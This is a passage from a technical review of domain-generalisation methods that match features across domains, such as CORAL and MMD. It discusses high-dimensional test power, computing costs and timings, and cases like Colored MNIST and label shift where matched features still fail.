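The shift is much easier to detect when it affects every feature. If all 2,048 means differ by 0.1, MMD² is about 0.0037, or five times the sampling error. Reddi and colleagues argue that kernel tests gained a reputation for working well in high dimensions because of this kind of setup. Gretton and colleagues had shifted every coordinate, which makes the two distributions easier to tell apart as d grows. For a fairer comparison, Reddi and colleagues propose holding the Kullback–Leibler divergence constant, since it governs how hard the distributions are for any test to tell apart. A shift of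 1 in a single feature keeps the divergence at ½ for every d. With the divergence held constant, the power of the MMD test fell with dimension at every bandwidth they tried, even though MMD's estimation error does not grow with dimension.

Whether this matters for domain generalisation depends on how widely the differences between domains are spread across feature directions. *Adaptive Methods for Aggregated Domain Generalization* (2021) provides some evidence from PACS. It sorted the feature directions by variance, took blocks of 256 consecutive directions, and trained a small network on each block to predict either the class or the domain. Leaving out the first few directions made the class much harder to predict but the domain slightly easier. Information about the domain is therefore not confined to the few directions with the most variance, and a shift in a single feature is probably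 too pessimistic a model of PACS. But CORAL gives low-variance directions very little weight, so it may miss much of the difference between domains in those directions.

### Distance concentration

The Gaussian kernel depends only on the distance between two examples, and in high dimensions these distances become nearly equal. With 2,048 independent features of variance 1, the squared distance between two examples averages 4,096 and has a standard deviation of 128. Shifting one feature's mean by 1 in one domain raises the average squared distance between examples from different domains to 4,097, an increase much smaller than the standard deviation.

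*A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (Chakraborty and Zhang, 2019) shows more generally that if the features depend on one another only weakly, the ratio of a distance to its typical size approaches 1 as the dimension d grows, with deviations of order 1/√d. An example's nearest neighbour is then almost as far away as its farthest.

Redundancy weakens this effect by lowering the effective dimension, d_eff. For normally distributed features, the standard deviation of the squared distance is √(2/d_eff) times its mean. This ratio is about 3% when d_eff is 2,048 and 20% when it is 50, regardless of how many features the network outputs.

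When distances hardly vary, a smooth function of distance is nearly a straight line over the range that occurs, and most of what a kernel could detect disappears. Chakraborty and Zhang show this for energy distance, which is equivalent to MMD with a particular kernel:

2E‖x − y‖ − E‖x − x′‖ − E‖y − y′‖

Energy distance is zero only if the two distributions are identical, but in high dimensions its main term is zero whenever the domains have the same means and the same total variance. In one numerical example, this term came within 2% of the full distance with as few as 20 dimensions. A proposed alternative adds up the absolute differences in each feature before taking a square root. It remains sensitive to any difference in the distribution of an individual feature.

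MMD can therefore do worse than CORAL in high dimensions, although in principle it detects more kinds of difference. Suppose 2,048 features form 1,024 independent pairs, and the correlation within every pair is +0.9 in one domain and −0.9 in the other, while all the means and variances agree. With σ² = 2,048, MMD² is only 0.00029, which is too small to detect reliably with 32 examples per domain because the sampling error is about 0.001. CORAL's squared gap of about 6,600 is easy to detect, because Li and Chen's estimate of it has a sampling error of about 460.

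Differences in higher moments are even harder to detect. According to *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension* (2022), if two distributions have the same first and second moments, the MMD test does no better than chance when the total sample grows more slowly than d^1.5. The theorem gives a growth rate, not an exact threshold, but 2,048^1.5 is about 93,000, and PACS has only about 2,500 images per domain. MMD's main advantage over CORAL is that it can detect differences beyond the first two moments, but with thousands of weakly dependent features it would probably have too little data to do so. Gao and Shao (2021), in *Two Sample Testing in High Dimension via Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, find that the test can still detect differences at moderately high dimension when sample size and dimension grow together.

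### Data near a low-dimensional surface

These results mostly assume that features are weakly dependent, but a trained network's features may all depend on a few underlying quantities. If so, the data lie near a surface, or manifold, whose intrinsic dimension (the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it) is much lower than d.

Cheng and Xie (2021), in *Kernel Two-Sample Tests for Manifold Data*, prove that the sample size a kernel test needs for data on a manifold depends on the intrinsic dimension, not on the number of features. They tested this on two datasets made by rotating an image of a handwritten 8 by random angles between 0 and 90 degrees, with a different distribution of angles in each dataset. The angle determines the whole image, so the intrinsic dimension is 1 and any extra pixels are redundant. The test's power did not fall when they increased the resolution from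 100 pixels to 1,600.

Their theory also allows for noise in every feature, with a standard deviation up to roughly the bandwidth divided by √d, so the whole noise vector must not be much longer than the bandwidth. This helps explain why irrelevant features are so harmful. In the example with one shifted feature, the other 2,047 together have a length of about 45. A bandwidth of about 45 can tolerate them but is too wide to respond much to a shift of 1.

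The best bandwidth can be well below the median distance when the data lie near a surface. On the rotated digits, the median rule gave a bandwidth of about 70 grey levels per pixel, but a bandwidth of 20 gave better results. With added noise of 20 grey levels, the test worked about as well as it did without noise for most bandwidths, though a bandwidth of 5 was too narrow.

Estimates of the intrinsic dimension of trained networks' features are low. *SeeSE3* (2026) covers 18 vision models, using images for which the theoretical value is 6, and most estimates were between 4 and 11. The estimate for CLIP was 9.6 with one common estimator and 7.8 with another. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) measured four image classifiers layer by layer. The estimates from all three of its estimators rose through the middle layers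 and fell towards the output, where matching methods usually apply their penalty.

These estimates of intrinsic dimension are suspect. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) proves that true intrinsic dimension cannot increase from one layer to the next in nearly all common architectures, so the increases researchers have repeatedly found must come from the estimators. The *SeeSE3* figures have the same problem, because the same estimator gave 5.0 for raw pixels and 9.6 for CLIP, although features computed from pixels cannot have a higher intrinsic dimension than the pixels. Schulte and Rügamer also show that the estimators greatly underestimate intrinsic dimension when it is high. They suggest that the estimates mainly reflect how evenly variance is spread over directions, which is close to what effective dimension measures directly.

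We would learn little about CORAL even from a correct intrinsic dimension, because CORAL's sampling offset depends on the effective dimension, which can be much higher. *IdEst* (2026) gives the example of a helix, where one number is enough to locate a point but the curve extends in all three directions of space. Features on a strongly curved surface can likewise have a low intrinsic dimension and a high effective dimension.

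### Which dimensions need to match

Even with perfect estimates, matching every dimension may be unnecessary. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) starts with a network that learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs whose top-left pixel is always red. At test time the pixel is yellow. That pixel is enough to tell training images from test images, so the divergence in Ben-David and colleagues' bound can take its maximum value, and the bound then guarantees nothing. Yet a classifier that ignores the pixel works as well as before.

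Their theorem assumes that the true labelling rule f depends on at most k features and that the learner considers only classifiers that do the same. Let A be the set of features used by f or by the learned classifier h, so A has at most 2k members. Given enough training examples, with high probability any such h that fits them all has a small error on every test distribution that agrees with the training distribution on A, even if all other features change arbitrarily. The number of examples needed grows only logarithmically with the total number of features.

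The proof uses the fact that whether h and f disagree on an example depends only on the features in A. If those features have the same joint distribution in training and testing, the two rules disagree equally often in both. A standard result about learning from a single distribution then bounds how often they disagree in training.

A classifier can fail in the test domain even when the distributions agree on the features that f uses. Suppose the correct label is x₁, and x₂ is 0 throughout training. A classifier that outputs x₁ when x₂ is 0 and the opposite when x₂ is 1 makes no training errors. If x₂ is always 1 in the test domain, this classifier is always wrong, even though x₁ has the same distribution as in training.

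The distributions can also differ on A, as long as any event with a non-negligible probability in testing had at least a fraction r of that probability in training. The number of examples needed then grows roughly in proportion to 1/r. This is a weaker requirement than the matching used in CORAL and MMD, because two domains can overlap well without equal means or covariances. When no classifier fits both domains perfectly, the error bound also includes the joint error J, as in Ben-David and colleagues' bound.

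A neural network's final classifier usually gives some weight to all 2,048 features, so it isn't sparse in this sense. Aaronson and colleagues therefore prove a second version in which f and h depend on a few directions, each of which can combine many features. This version suits a linear final classifier, which on PACS computes seven scores. Only the differences between the scores affect the prediction, so the classifier uses at most six directions. If the correct labels also depend on at most six directions, the domains need to agree on at most 12 of the 2,048 dimensions for the argument about disagreement to hold. CORAL and MMD penalise differences in all 2,048, including differences that cannot affect any prediction.

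The theorem does not provide a way to find the right directions, which depend on the final trained classifier and on an unknown labelling rule. Also, if the penalty covered only the directions the classifier currently uses, training could shift the classifier to other directions, where the domains may still differ.

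## Computing cost

Nguyen and colleagues' third criticism is that matching requires more computation as the number of dimensions, d, grows, and that this makes it less effective. The computation does grow with d, but with 2,048 features it is tiny compared with the computation needed to run the network. The training times they report differ by much more than the extra computation can explain.

### Counting operations

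Suppose there are five training domains, with b = 32 examples from each and d = 2,048 features per example. Computing one domain's covariance matrix requires multiplying every pair of features for each example and adding up the results. This takes b·d² multiply-adds (one multiplication and one addition each), or about 134 million. The matrix has d² entries, which occupy about 17 MB at 32-bit precision.

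Computing MMD requires the distance between every pair of examples, and each distance takes about d multiply-adds. Comparing one batch of b = 32 examples with another therefore takes b²·d, or 2.1 million, multiply-adds, and the resulting 1,024 similarities take up only 4 kB. With m = 5 domains, there are 15 such blocks of similarities to compute, one within each domain and one for each of the m(m − 1)/2 = 10 pairs of domains.

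ResNet-50 uses about 4.1 billion multiply-adds to turn one image of standard size into features, so 160 images take 656 billion.

| Forward pass, 5 domains of 32 examples | Multiply-adds | Share of ResNet-50's |
|---|---|---|
| MMD | 31 million | 0.005% |
| CORAL, computing each covariance matrix once | 671 million | 0.1% |
| CORAL, recomputing both matrices for every pair | 2.7 billion | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 656 billion | 100% |

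The backward pass, which computes the gradients, takes roughly twice as much computation as the forward pass for both the network and the penalty, so their shares of the total barely change. A full training step takes about 2 trillion multiply-adds for the network and 2 billion for CORAL. DomainBed's code recomputes the matrices for every pair, which raises CORAL's total to 8 billion.

Larger batches do not change CORAL's share of the computation, because each image adds a fixed number of multiply-adds to both the covariance calculation (d², or 4.2 million) and the network (4.1 billion).

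CORAL can also avoid the d² cost altogether. Let X and Y be the b × d matrices of features from two domains, after subtracting each batch's mean. Then

‖C_e − C_f‖² = (‖XXᵀ‖² + ‖YYᵀ‖² − 2‖XYᵀ‖²) / (b − 1)²

The matrices on the right are only 32 × 32, because their entries are inner products between examples. This formula gives exactly the same penalty as before with about a twentieth of the arithmetic, which grows in proportion to d instead of d². Li and Chen's estimate, which removes the sampling offset, also uses only these inner products.

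Comparing each domain's covariance matrix with the average matrix, instead of with every other domain's, also reduces the number of comparisons from ten to five. The result is the same because the sum of squared gaps over all pairs of domains equals m times the sum of each domain's squared gap from the average. CausIRL makes only one comparison, but its two pools together still contain all 160 examples, so computing their covariances takes the same 671 million multiply-adds as computing the five domains' matrices once each.

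### When width becomes expensive

With the ordinary formula, CORAL needs a tenth as much arithmetic as ResNet-50 at about 20,000 features and an equal amount at about 64,000. Memory runs out sooner, because at 64,000 features one covariance matrix takes 16 GB and five take 82 GB.

An ordinary network such as ResNet-50 has 100,352 numbers just before its final averaging step, 2,048 at each of 49 positions in the image. Computing the covariances of all of them would take about 2.5 times as much arithmetic as running the network, and each covariance matrix would fill 40 GB.

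Gradients can have even more entries than features. Dong and colleagues match both across domains, but they use only the final classifier's gradients, to save time and memory. This classifier has 2,048 weights per class, so each example's gradient has 14,336 entries on PACS (7 classes) and 706,560 on DomainNet (345 classes). A covariance matrix for the DomainNet gradients would take up 2 TB. Dong and colleagues avoid this by matching each entry separately, so they store b·d numbers per domain instead of d².

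They report that the whole method, including feature matching, adds little to the cost of ERM:

| Dataset | Classes | Extra time | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 7 | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| OfficeHome | 65 | 2.9% | 3.8% |
| DomainNet | 345 | 5.0% | 23.1% |

The extra memory on DomainNet is about 3.1 GB. One copy of the classifier gradients for 160 examples takes 452 MB, and the method needs several copies because it sorts the entries and keeps a moving average. One copy of the features takes 1.3 MB. The 23.1% increase therefore comes almost entirely from matching gradients, and is a poor guide to the memory needed to match 2,048 features.

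The 5.0% increase in time may slightly understate the overhead of a step that matches gradients, because the method leaves the gradient-matching penalty off for the first 1,500 of 5,000 steps by default. If all the extra time came from the other 3,500 steps, their overhead would be about 7%. The relative overhead is also higher for small networks. On Colored MNIST, where the network needs much less computation than ResNet-50, the method added 14.6% to the training time, but this was only about 43 seconds.

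Comparing even very large gradients can take little computation. For a linear classifier, an example's gradient is the outer product of its feature vector and its vector of prediction errors. The inner product of two such gradients equals the inner product of their feature vectors times the inner product of their error vectors, and these vectors are much shorter than the gradients. With the inner-product formula, CORAL could therefore compare the covariances of all 706,560 gradient entries using little more computation than it needs to compare the features.

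### The timings behind the charge

Nguyen and colleagues measured the training time of CORAL and two versions of their own method. Their method matches losses, so each example contributes a single number. One version compares every domain's losses with the pooled losses of all domains, while the other compares only the losses of the domain with the highest average loss with the pooled losses.

| Dataset | Training domains | CORAL | Every domain | Worst domain only |
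|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 3 | 4,485 s | 4,783 s | 4,214 s |
| VLCS | 3 | 6,329 s | 9,441 s | 6,151 s |
| OfficeHome | 3 | 4,762 s | 5,467 s | 4,588 s |
| TerraIncognita | 3 | 2,973 s | 4,040 s | 2,697 s |
| DomainNet | 5 | 11,504 s | 9,854 s | 7,749 s |

They attribute CORAL's longer running time to its high-dimensional feature vectors. The worst-domain version, which matches single numbers, was faster than CORAL on all five datasets, by 33% on DomainNet and 3% to 9% on the others. But the every-domain version also matches single numbers, and it was slower than CORAL on four of the five, including by 7% on PACS and 49% on VLCS.

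The number of comparisons fits this pattern better than the number of dimensions does. With three training domains, CORAL and the every-domain version both make three comparisons. With five, as on DomainNet, CORAL makes ten and the every-domain version makes five. DomainNet is the only dataset on which CORAL was slower. Each comparison of losses also involves several calculations, as Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2024) report averaging each MMD over eight kernel bandwidths in *Supplementary Material for Domain Generalisation via Risk Distribution Matching*.

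Still, neither explanation accounts for the size of the differences. On PACS, with the default of 88 examples per domain, DomainBed's version of CORAL needs about 2.2 billion multiply-adds per step to compute its covariances. The every-domain version evaluates about 2.4 million kernel values, roughly a thousandth of the work, but took five minutes longer.

The measured gap on DomainNet between CORAL and the worst-domain version is 3,755 seconds, or more than an hour, which is just as hard to explain by the amount of arithmetic. At the default of 40 examples per domain, CORAL's penalty takes about 10 billion multiply-adds per step, including the backward pass. An Nvidia V100, the graphics card used, can do about 7 trillion per second, so 5,000 steps would take about 7 seconds at full speed. Moving the covariance matrices in and out of memory takes longer than multiplying, but the total would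 probably still be under a minute.

Other factors must also affect the timings substantially. PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome have the same number of training domains and, by default, the same batch size, image size and network. Going from one comparison of losses to three should therefore add the same amount of time on each, but it added 569 seconds on PACS, 879 on OfficeHome and 3,290 on VLCS.

Training on DomainNet is slow even without a matching penalty. In Dong and colleagues' runs, ERM processed about 228 images per second on PACS and 79 on DomainNet, with the same kind of network and graphics card. Reading image files and periodically evaluating the model on such a large dataset could both contribute. If these delays varied between Nguyen and colleagues' runs, the differences could easily exceed the time the penalty adds.

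Nguyen and colleagues' method also starts with plain ERM, by default for 1,500 of the 5,000 steps, or 2,400 on DomainNet. They do not say whether the timings include this stage, or whether CORAL also had it in the timed runs. They do say that the DomainNet comparison used identical settings, including the number of training iterations. If CORAL computed its penalty at every step while their method used plain ERM for 2,400 steps, the comparison was unfair to CORAL. If CORAL's penalty accounted for the whole gap on DomainNet, at about 0.75 seconds per step, letting CORAL skip the penalty for the same 2,400 steps would shrink the gap from 3,755 seconds to about 1,950.

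### Other timings

Results with a smaller network also suggest that the size of the covariance matrix has little effect on training time. *Simple Domain Generalization Methods are Strong Baselines for Open Domain Generalization* reports times for ResNet-18, which has 512 features. With batches of 32, computing a covariance matrix takes 16 times as much arithmetic as computing a block of distances for MMD, but one pass through the PACS training data took 10.29 seconds with CORAL and 10.21 with MMD, compared with 6.37 for ERM. On Office-Home, the times were 16.76, 16.60 and 15.92 seconds, respectively. CORAL therefore added 62% to the time on PACS and 5% on Office-Home, with the same number of features. The PACS times show that a penalty can slow training far more than its arithmetic suggests, but MMD slowed it about as much as CORAL did.

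Extra passes through the network have a much clearer effect on training time. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) proposes a method for training with a penalty, and the method needs a separate backward pass for each domain. Applying it to CORAL, with the penalty unchanged, increased the time for one pass through the data from 19 to 72 minutes on Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue slides from different hospitals, and from 9 to 41 minutes on FMoW, a dataset of satellite images.

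Matching something very large need not take much memory. Fish, for example, encourages the gradients of the whole network to agree across domains, but it does so by taking ordinary training steps on one domain after another and never builds a covariance matrix. In Nguyen and colleagues' measurements on DomainNet, Fish took almost exactly as long as CORAL (11,502 seconds) but used 5.26 GiB of memory instead of 17.00. On PACS, it used 7.97 GiB instead of 21.81 but took 69% longer.

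### Memory and batch size

The choice of penalty has little effect on memory use. On DomainNet, CORAL used 17.00 GiB and the worst-domain version used 16.23 GiB, less than 5% apart. On PACS, CORAL used 21.81 GiB, the worst-domain version 21.71 GiB and the every-domain version 21.87 GiB. PACS has fewer training domains than DomainNet but needed more memory because its batches were larger. At the default batch sizes, CORAL used between 84 and 88 MiB per image on all five datasets, and ERM used the same amount in Dong and colleagues' runs with ResNet-50. Nearly all of this memory holds the network's intermediate results, which the backward pass needs whatever the penalty.

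CORAL's covariance matrices take up too little memory to force people to use much smaller batches, which would make matching less effective by giving poorer estimates. The five matrices take up about as much memory as one extra image in a batch of 160. If a program also stores the differences between all ten pairs, the total is equivalent to about three images.

High dimension can increase memory use indirectly, by raising the number of examples needed for a good estimate. If all 2,048 features are independent, the ordinary CORAL penalty needs about 2,050 examples per domain to bring unequal variances together. At 85 MiB per image, that would take about 850 GiB for five domains. With an effective dimension of 50, it needs about 52 examples per domain, or 22 GiB in total, which fits on the 32 GB card that Nguyen and colleagues used. Li and Chen's estimate avoids this requirement with almost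 no extra memory or time.

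## Why perfectly matched features can still fail

Better estimates can remove much of the error that comes from small batches and large numbers of features. Other failures would remain even if a network had only one or two features and researchers knew every distribution exactly. One such failure occurs in Colored MNIST, a dataset of tinted digits, and is simple enough to work out by hand.

### Colored MNIST by hand

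*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced the dataset, which is built as follows:

1. Give the digits 0 to 4 a preliminary label of 0, and the digits 5 to 9 a preliminary label of 1.
2. Flip this label with probability 25%. The result is the final label, which the network has to predict.
3. Colour the digit red if the final label is 1 and green if it is 0, then swap the colour with probability 10% in one training domain, 20% in the other and 90% in the test domain.

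*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) simplifies each image to two bits, one for shape (0–4 or 5–9) and one for colour. If the two labels are equally common, half the digits are red in every domain. A feature that records only colour therefore has the same distribution in all three domains, as does one that records only shape, so any matching penalty is zero for both.

Features that combine the two bits, shape and colour, do not match across the training domains. Shape and colour agree on 70% of images in one training domain, 65% in the other and 30% in the test domain. A feature sorts the four possible combinations of shape and colour into groups. A group has the same probability in both training domains only if it contains equal numbers of agreeing and disagreeing combinations. Only shape, colour and a constant feature meet this condition for every group.

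The classification loss then decides between them:

| Feature | Training accuracy | Training loss | Test accuracy | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 85% | 0.42 | 10% | 1.72 |
| Shape | 75% | 0.56 | 75% | 0.56 |
| Constant | 50% | 0.69 | 50% | 0.69 |

Colour has the lowest loss in training and the highest in testing. Without a penalty, a network can lower its training loss to 0.35 by using both shape and colour, but it still always predicts the label that the colour indicates. A heavy penalty would make it drop shape and keep colour, and its test accuracy would still be 10%. More images would not help, and neither would adding unlabelled test images to the penalty, because half of those are red, as in training.

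### The matching-only experiment

Dong and colleagues tested feature matching without their gradient penalty on DomainBed's version of the task, which holds out each of the three domains in turn. Feature matching averaged 57.7% accuracy, compared with 57.8% for ERM. On the domain with reversed colours, it scored 28.8% and ERM scored 28.7%. The feature-matching penalty compares features one at a time, so the difficulty of estimating a high-dimensional distribution does not explain the result.

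The averages are much higher than 28% because the other two cases are easier. When the reversed domain is one of the two training domains, colour predicts the correct label for only 45% or 50% of the training images, so ERM learns to use shape and scores 71.8% and 72.9%.

Matching gradients alone raised the average to 71.1%, and matching both gradients and features raised it to 72.0%. An example's gradient depends on its label as well as its features, so the distribution of gradients, unlike that of features, can show that colour predicts the label better in one domain than in another.

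MMD's penalty may have removed information about both colour and shape. MMD scored 50.6% on the reversed domain, compared with 31.1% for CORAL and 24.9% for DANN, but a constant feature would also score about 50% there, and MMD did worse than ERM on the other two domains. Dong and colleagues selected all these models by accuracy on the test domain, which probably helps explain why even ERM beat the 10% that colour alone would give.

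### Lining up the wrong examples

Matching can also cause failure even when a single classifier would have been perfect in both domains. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one input, x. In the source domain, x is uniform between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 when x is above −½. In the target domain, x is uniform between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 when x is below 1½. A classifier that answers 1 between −½ and 1½ makes no errors in either domain.

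Now suppose a network adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both domains become uniform between 0 and 1, so they match perfectly. But the label is now 1 for source values in the upper half of that interval and for target values in the lower half. Any classifier gets each value wrong in exactly one domain, so its two error rates add to 1. The joint error J in Ben-David and colleagues' bound has therefore risen from 0 to 1.

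The network could instead have reflected the target, replacing x with 2 − x. The matching penalty would also be zero, and one threshold at ½ would classify both domains perfectly. If both were training domains, both would have labels, so the classification loss would rule out the bad alignment. It can't do this for a domain the network has never seen.

A network can create a similar problem just by discarding information. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) describes a version of Colored MNIST in which the full image predicts the label the same way in every domain, so there is no concept shift. But colour alone predicts the label very differently across domains, so a network that keeps only colour turns covariate shift into concept shift.

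### Different label proportions

Perfect matching also forces errors when a class is more common in some domains than in others. If giraffes again appear in 80% of photographs and 20% of sketches, Zhao and Gordon's theorem implies that the error rates in the two domains add up to at least 0.6.

Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound that also covers imperfect matching:

error_S + error_T ≥ ½ (√JS(labels) − √JS(features))²

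Here JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two domains, measured in bits so that it lies between 0 and 1. The bound applies when, by this measure, the labels differ at least as much as the features do.

The proof uses the triangle inequality, which √JS obeys because it is a distance. The distance between the two domains' label distributions is at most the sum of three distances: from the true labels to the predictions in S, from the predictions in S to those in T, and from the predictions to the true labels in T. The first is at most the square root of the error rate in S, and the third is at most the square root of the error rate in T. The second is at most √JS(features), because the network computes its predictions from the features. Rearranging gives the bound.

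For the giraffes, JS(labels) is 0.278. With perfect matching, the two error rates must add up to at least 0.139, a much weaker bound than the 0.6 from Zhao and Gordon's theorem. If JS(features) is 0.1, the minimum falls to 0.022, and it reaches zero when JS(features) equals JS(labels). Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020) extend the bound to any number of classes in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, and point out that it holds even with unlimited data.

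Zhao and colleagues also trained DANN to transfer between three collections of digits with different label proportions. Accuracy on the target rose for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually declined, while accuracy on the source kept improving. This is consistent with the bound, but the collections also differ in style, so aligning the wrong digits with each other could have contributed.

### Matching class by class

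One remedy is to match the features separately within each class, as CDANN does. Tachet des Combes and colleagues call such a match generalized label shift and prove that if it holds exactly,

error_S + error_T ≤ 2 × (error rate of the worst class in S)

This is because each class then has the same error rate in both domains, and a domain's overall error rate is the average of its class error rates, weighted by class proportions. Suppose a network misclassifies 2% of giraffes and 5% of other images. Although giraffes make up 80% of the photographs and only 20% of the sketches, the network's overall error rate is 2.6% on the photographs and 4.4% on the sketches.

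Class-by-class matching also solves the two-bit version of Colored MNIST. Among digits with label 1, 90% are red in one training domain and 80% in the other, so colour no longer matches within the class. Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in both domains. The only features that match within each class are shape and a constant, and shape has the lower loss.

In practice the improvement was much smaller. In Dong and colleagues' results, CDANN reached 33.8 ± 6.4% on the reversed domain, compared with 24.9% for DANN. Small batches could be part of the reason. With DomainBed's default of 64 images per domain, each label has about 32, so the difference between the two domains' shares of red digits within a label has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, nearly as large as the real difference of 10 points. This sampling problem arises even with a single feature.

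Class-by-class matching has other limits. A constant feature satisfies it perfectly, as it does overall matching. The guarantee also requires the classes to match in the unseen domain, where nobody has labels.

In domain adaptation, unlabelled target images can partly make up for the missing labels. Suppose a classifier answers "giraffe" for 90% of giraffes, 10% of other images, and 26% of the target images. If the features match within each class, the true share p of giraffes in the target satisfies 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.26, so p is 20%. Tachet des Combes and colleagues use this idea to reweight the source classes before matching the domains overall. In domain generalisation there are no target images, although the class proportions in the training domains are known from their labels.

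*Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* addresses changes in label proportions and in the appearance of each class together. It bounds the risk on a held-out domain by the sum of three terms:

- the average risk on the other domains
- for each class, the change in its proportion times its risk on the other domains, summed over classes
- a constant times the average Wasserstein distance between each class's features in the held-out domain and in the others

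In the giraffe example with perfectly matched classes, the third term is zero. The first two terms are 2.6% and 4.2%, so the bound is 6.8%, while the true error rate is 4.4%.

The method, RC-ALIGN, holds out each training domain in turn. It updates the network on the remaining domains and then adjusts the original weights so that the updated network also does well on the held-out one. Its alignment loss pulls each example's features towards the average for its class in other domains, relative to the averages for other classes.

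The paper argues that this loss controls the Wasserstein term, but its bound does not show that. The bound adds the diameter of the feature space to the alignment loss, and no Wasserstein distance in that space can exceed the diameter, so the bound would hold even if reducing the alignment loss had no effect on the distance. The reported accuracy is better evidence for the method. The paper reports higher accuracy than earlier methods on standard benchmarks and on data with very unequal classes.

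### Which condition fits the problem

Whether features should match overall or within classes depends on how the data arise. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, look for features that would stay the same if a spurious factor, such as the lighting in a clinic, changed. They assume that the factor does not cause the label but shares a hidden cause with it, and that only the distribution of this hidden cause varies between domains. Three kinds of causal structure are then possible, and each implies a different condition on good features:

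| Structure | Example | What stays the same across domains |
|---|---|---|
| The label affects the input | An eye disease changes a photograph of the retina | The features within each class |
| The input affects the label, and a hidden cause also affects both | A review's text affects whether readers find it helpful, and cheerful people both write and judge differently | The features overall |
| The input contains causes and effects of the label | Medical tests measure both causes and effects of a disease | The label's distribution, given the features |

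CORAL and MMD in their usual form impose the second condition. In Colored MNIST, shape satisfies all three conditions, but colour satisfies only the second. Wang and Veitch warn that imposing the wrong condition can make a network more dependent on spurious factors. In the hand calculation, for example, a heavy penalty replaces a mixture of shape and colour with colour alone.

Even the right matching condition is necessary for good features but may not be sufficient. In the second structure, where overall matching is correct, Wang and Veitch cannot give a general guarantee of accuracy in a new domain, because the relation between features and label may still change. The first structure is safer because, if the network has actually removed the influence of the spurious factors, its risk can change only if the label proportions change.

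They argue that many benchmark tasks have the first structure, which would favour class-by-class matching. Dong and colleagues' results support this only slightly. CDANN did at least as well as DANN on all seven datasets, but its largest gain outside Colored MNIST was 0.6 percentage points, and both averaged less than ERM overall.

### Too few domains

Features that match in three domains may not match in a fourth. With 2,048 features, the differences between three domains' mean vectors span at most two directions, so the three means agree exactly in the other 2,046, however different the domains are. A network can match the means perfectly by discarding those two directions, but a fourth domain may differ in any of the rest.

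Having many features does cause this problem, but the problem depends on how d compares with the number of domains, m, and more examples from the same domains would not reduce it. None of Nguyen and colleagues' three criticisms covers it.

Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, looked for such failures in trained networks. They split the error on unseen domains into four parts by measuring four error rates in order:

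1. the network's error on the training domains
2. the error on the test domains of the best classifier for those domains alone, using the same features
3. the error on the test domains of the best single classifier for training and test domains together
4. the network's actual error on the test domains

The first part is the first error rate, and each later part is the increase from one rate to the next. For example, rates of 2%, 10%, 15% and 30% would give parts of 2, 8, 5 and 15 percentage points. The largest part would come from the choice of classifier, since a better one exists for the same features.

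On Colored MNIST, Galstyan and colleagues found that most algorithms made features match across the training domains but not across the unseen ones. A network that uses both shape and colour would behave this way, because the two agree on 70% and 65% of images in the two training domains but only 30% of test images. On Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue slides, features became more alike across all domains, but those from unseen domains also became less useful for classification. When the researchers kept the features fixed and adjusted only the classifier, accuracy on unseen domains improved significantly. They conclude that matched features are neither necessary nor sufficient for generalisation.

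The number of domains needed depends on the method and the assumptions. *Invariant Risk Minimization* requires the same classifier to be best in every training domain. For linear models, it proves that this condition extends to unseen domains if there are more than d − r + d/r sufficiently varied training domains, where d is the number of inputs and r is the number of independent directions that the representation keeps. With d = 2,048 and r = 6, that is almost 2,400 domains. The paper calls this pessimistic because two domains were often enough in its experiments.

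Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2022), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, prove a much better result for a form of matching. Their algorithm works in rounds:

1. Take a group of training domains that no earlier round has used.
2. Find the largest set of directions in which the features, within each class, have the same second moments (average products of pairs) throughout the group.
3. Discard all other directions and repeat with a new group, until only as many directions remain as there are invariant features.
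4. Train a classifier on the remaining features, using all the training domains.

Spurious features that happen to match in one group of domains are unlikely to match again in the next, so each round of matching removes a constant fraction of the spurious directions. The number of domains needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious directions, apart from further logarithmic factors. By contrast, ERM and invariant risk minimisation can fail when there are no more domains than spurious directions.

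The proof relies on strong assumptions. The input is a linear mixture of invariant and spurious features, both normally distributed within each class. The invariant features have the same distribution in every domain, while the covariances of the spurious features include a random component that varies between domains. The algorithm is given unlimited examples from each domain and the number of invariant features. Under the same assumptions, a simpler algorithm needs only a constant number of domains, but Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues call it extremely brittle because it depends on specific details of the model.

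Logarithmic growth can still require more domains than most datasets have. If each round halves the number of spurious directions, removing 2,048 of them takes about 11 rounds. Each round needs at least two new domains, so 11 rounds need at least 22, and PACS has three for training. The usual form of CORAL also differs from this algorithm because it matches features only once, ignores class when matching, and compares the same domains throughout training. So although the theorem shows that matching can work with relatively few domains, it does not guarantee that CORAL will work on PACS.

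In *Causal Balancing for Domain Generalization*, Wang, Saxon and colleagues (2022) change the training batches instead of matching features. For each image, they look for images with different labels but similar spurious factors. On Colored MNIST, this would ideally pair each red digit labelled 1 with a red digit labelled 0, so colour would no longer predict the label and ERM would learn to use shape.

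Their method has to infer the spurious factors from the data, so it also needs enough domains. It is guaranteed to recover the factors only if there are more combinations of class and domain than parameters describing them. PACS has seven classes and three training domains, which makes 21 combinations. If each factor is normally distributed and needs two parameters, the guarantee covers at most ten factors, and the differences between photographs, paintings and cartoons may well involve more.

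## Methods that match fewer dimensions

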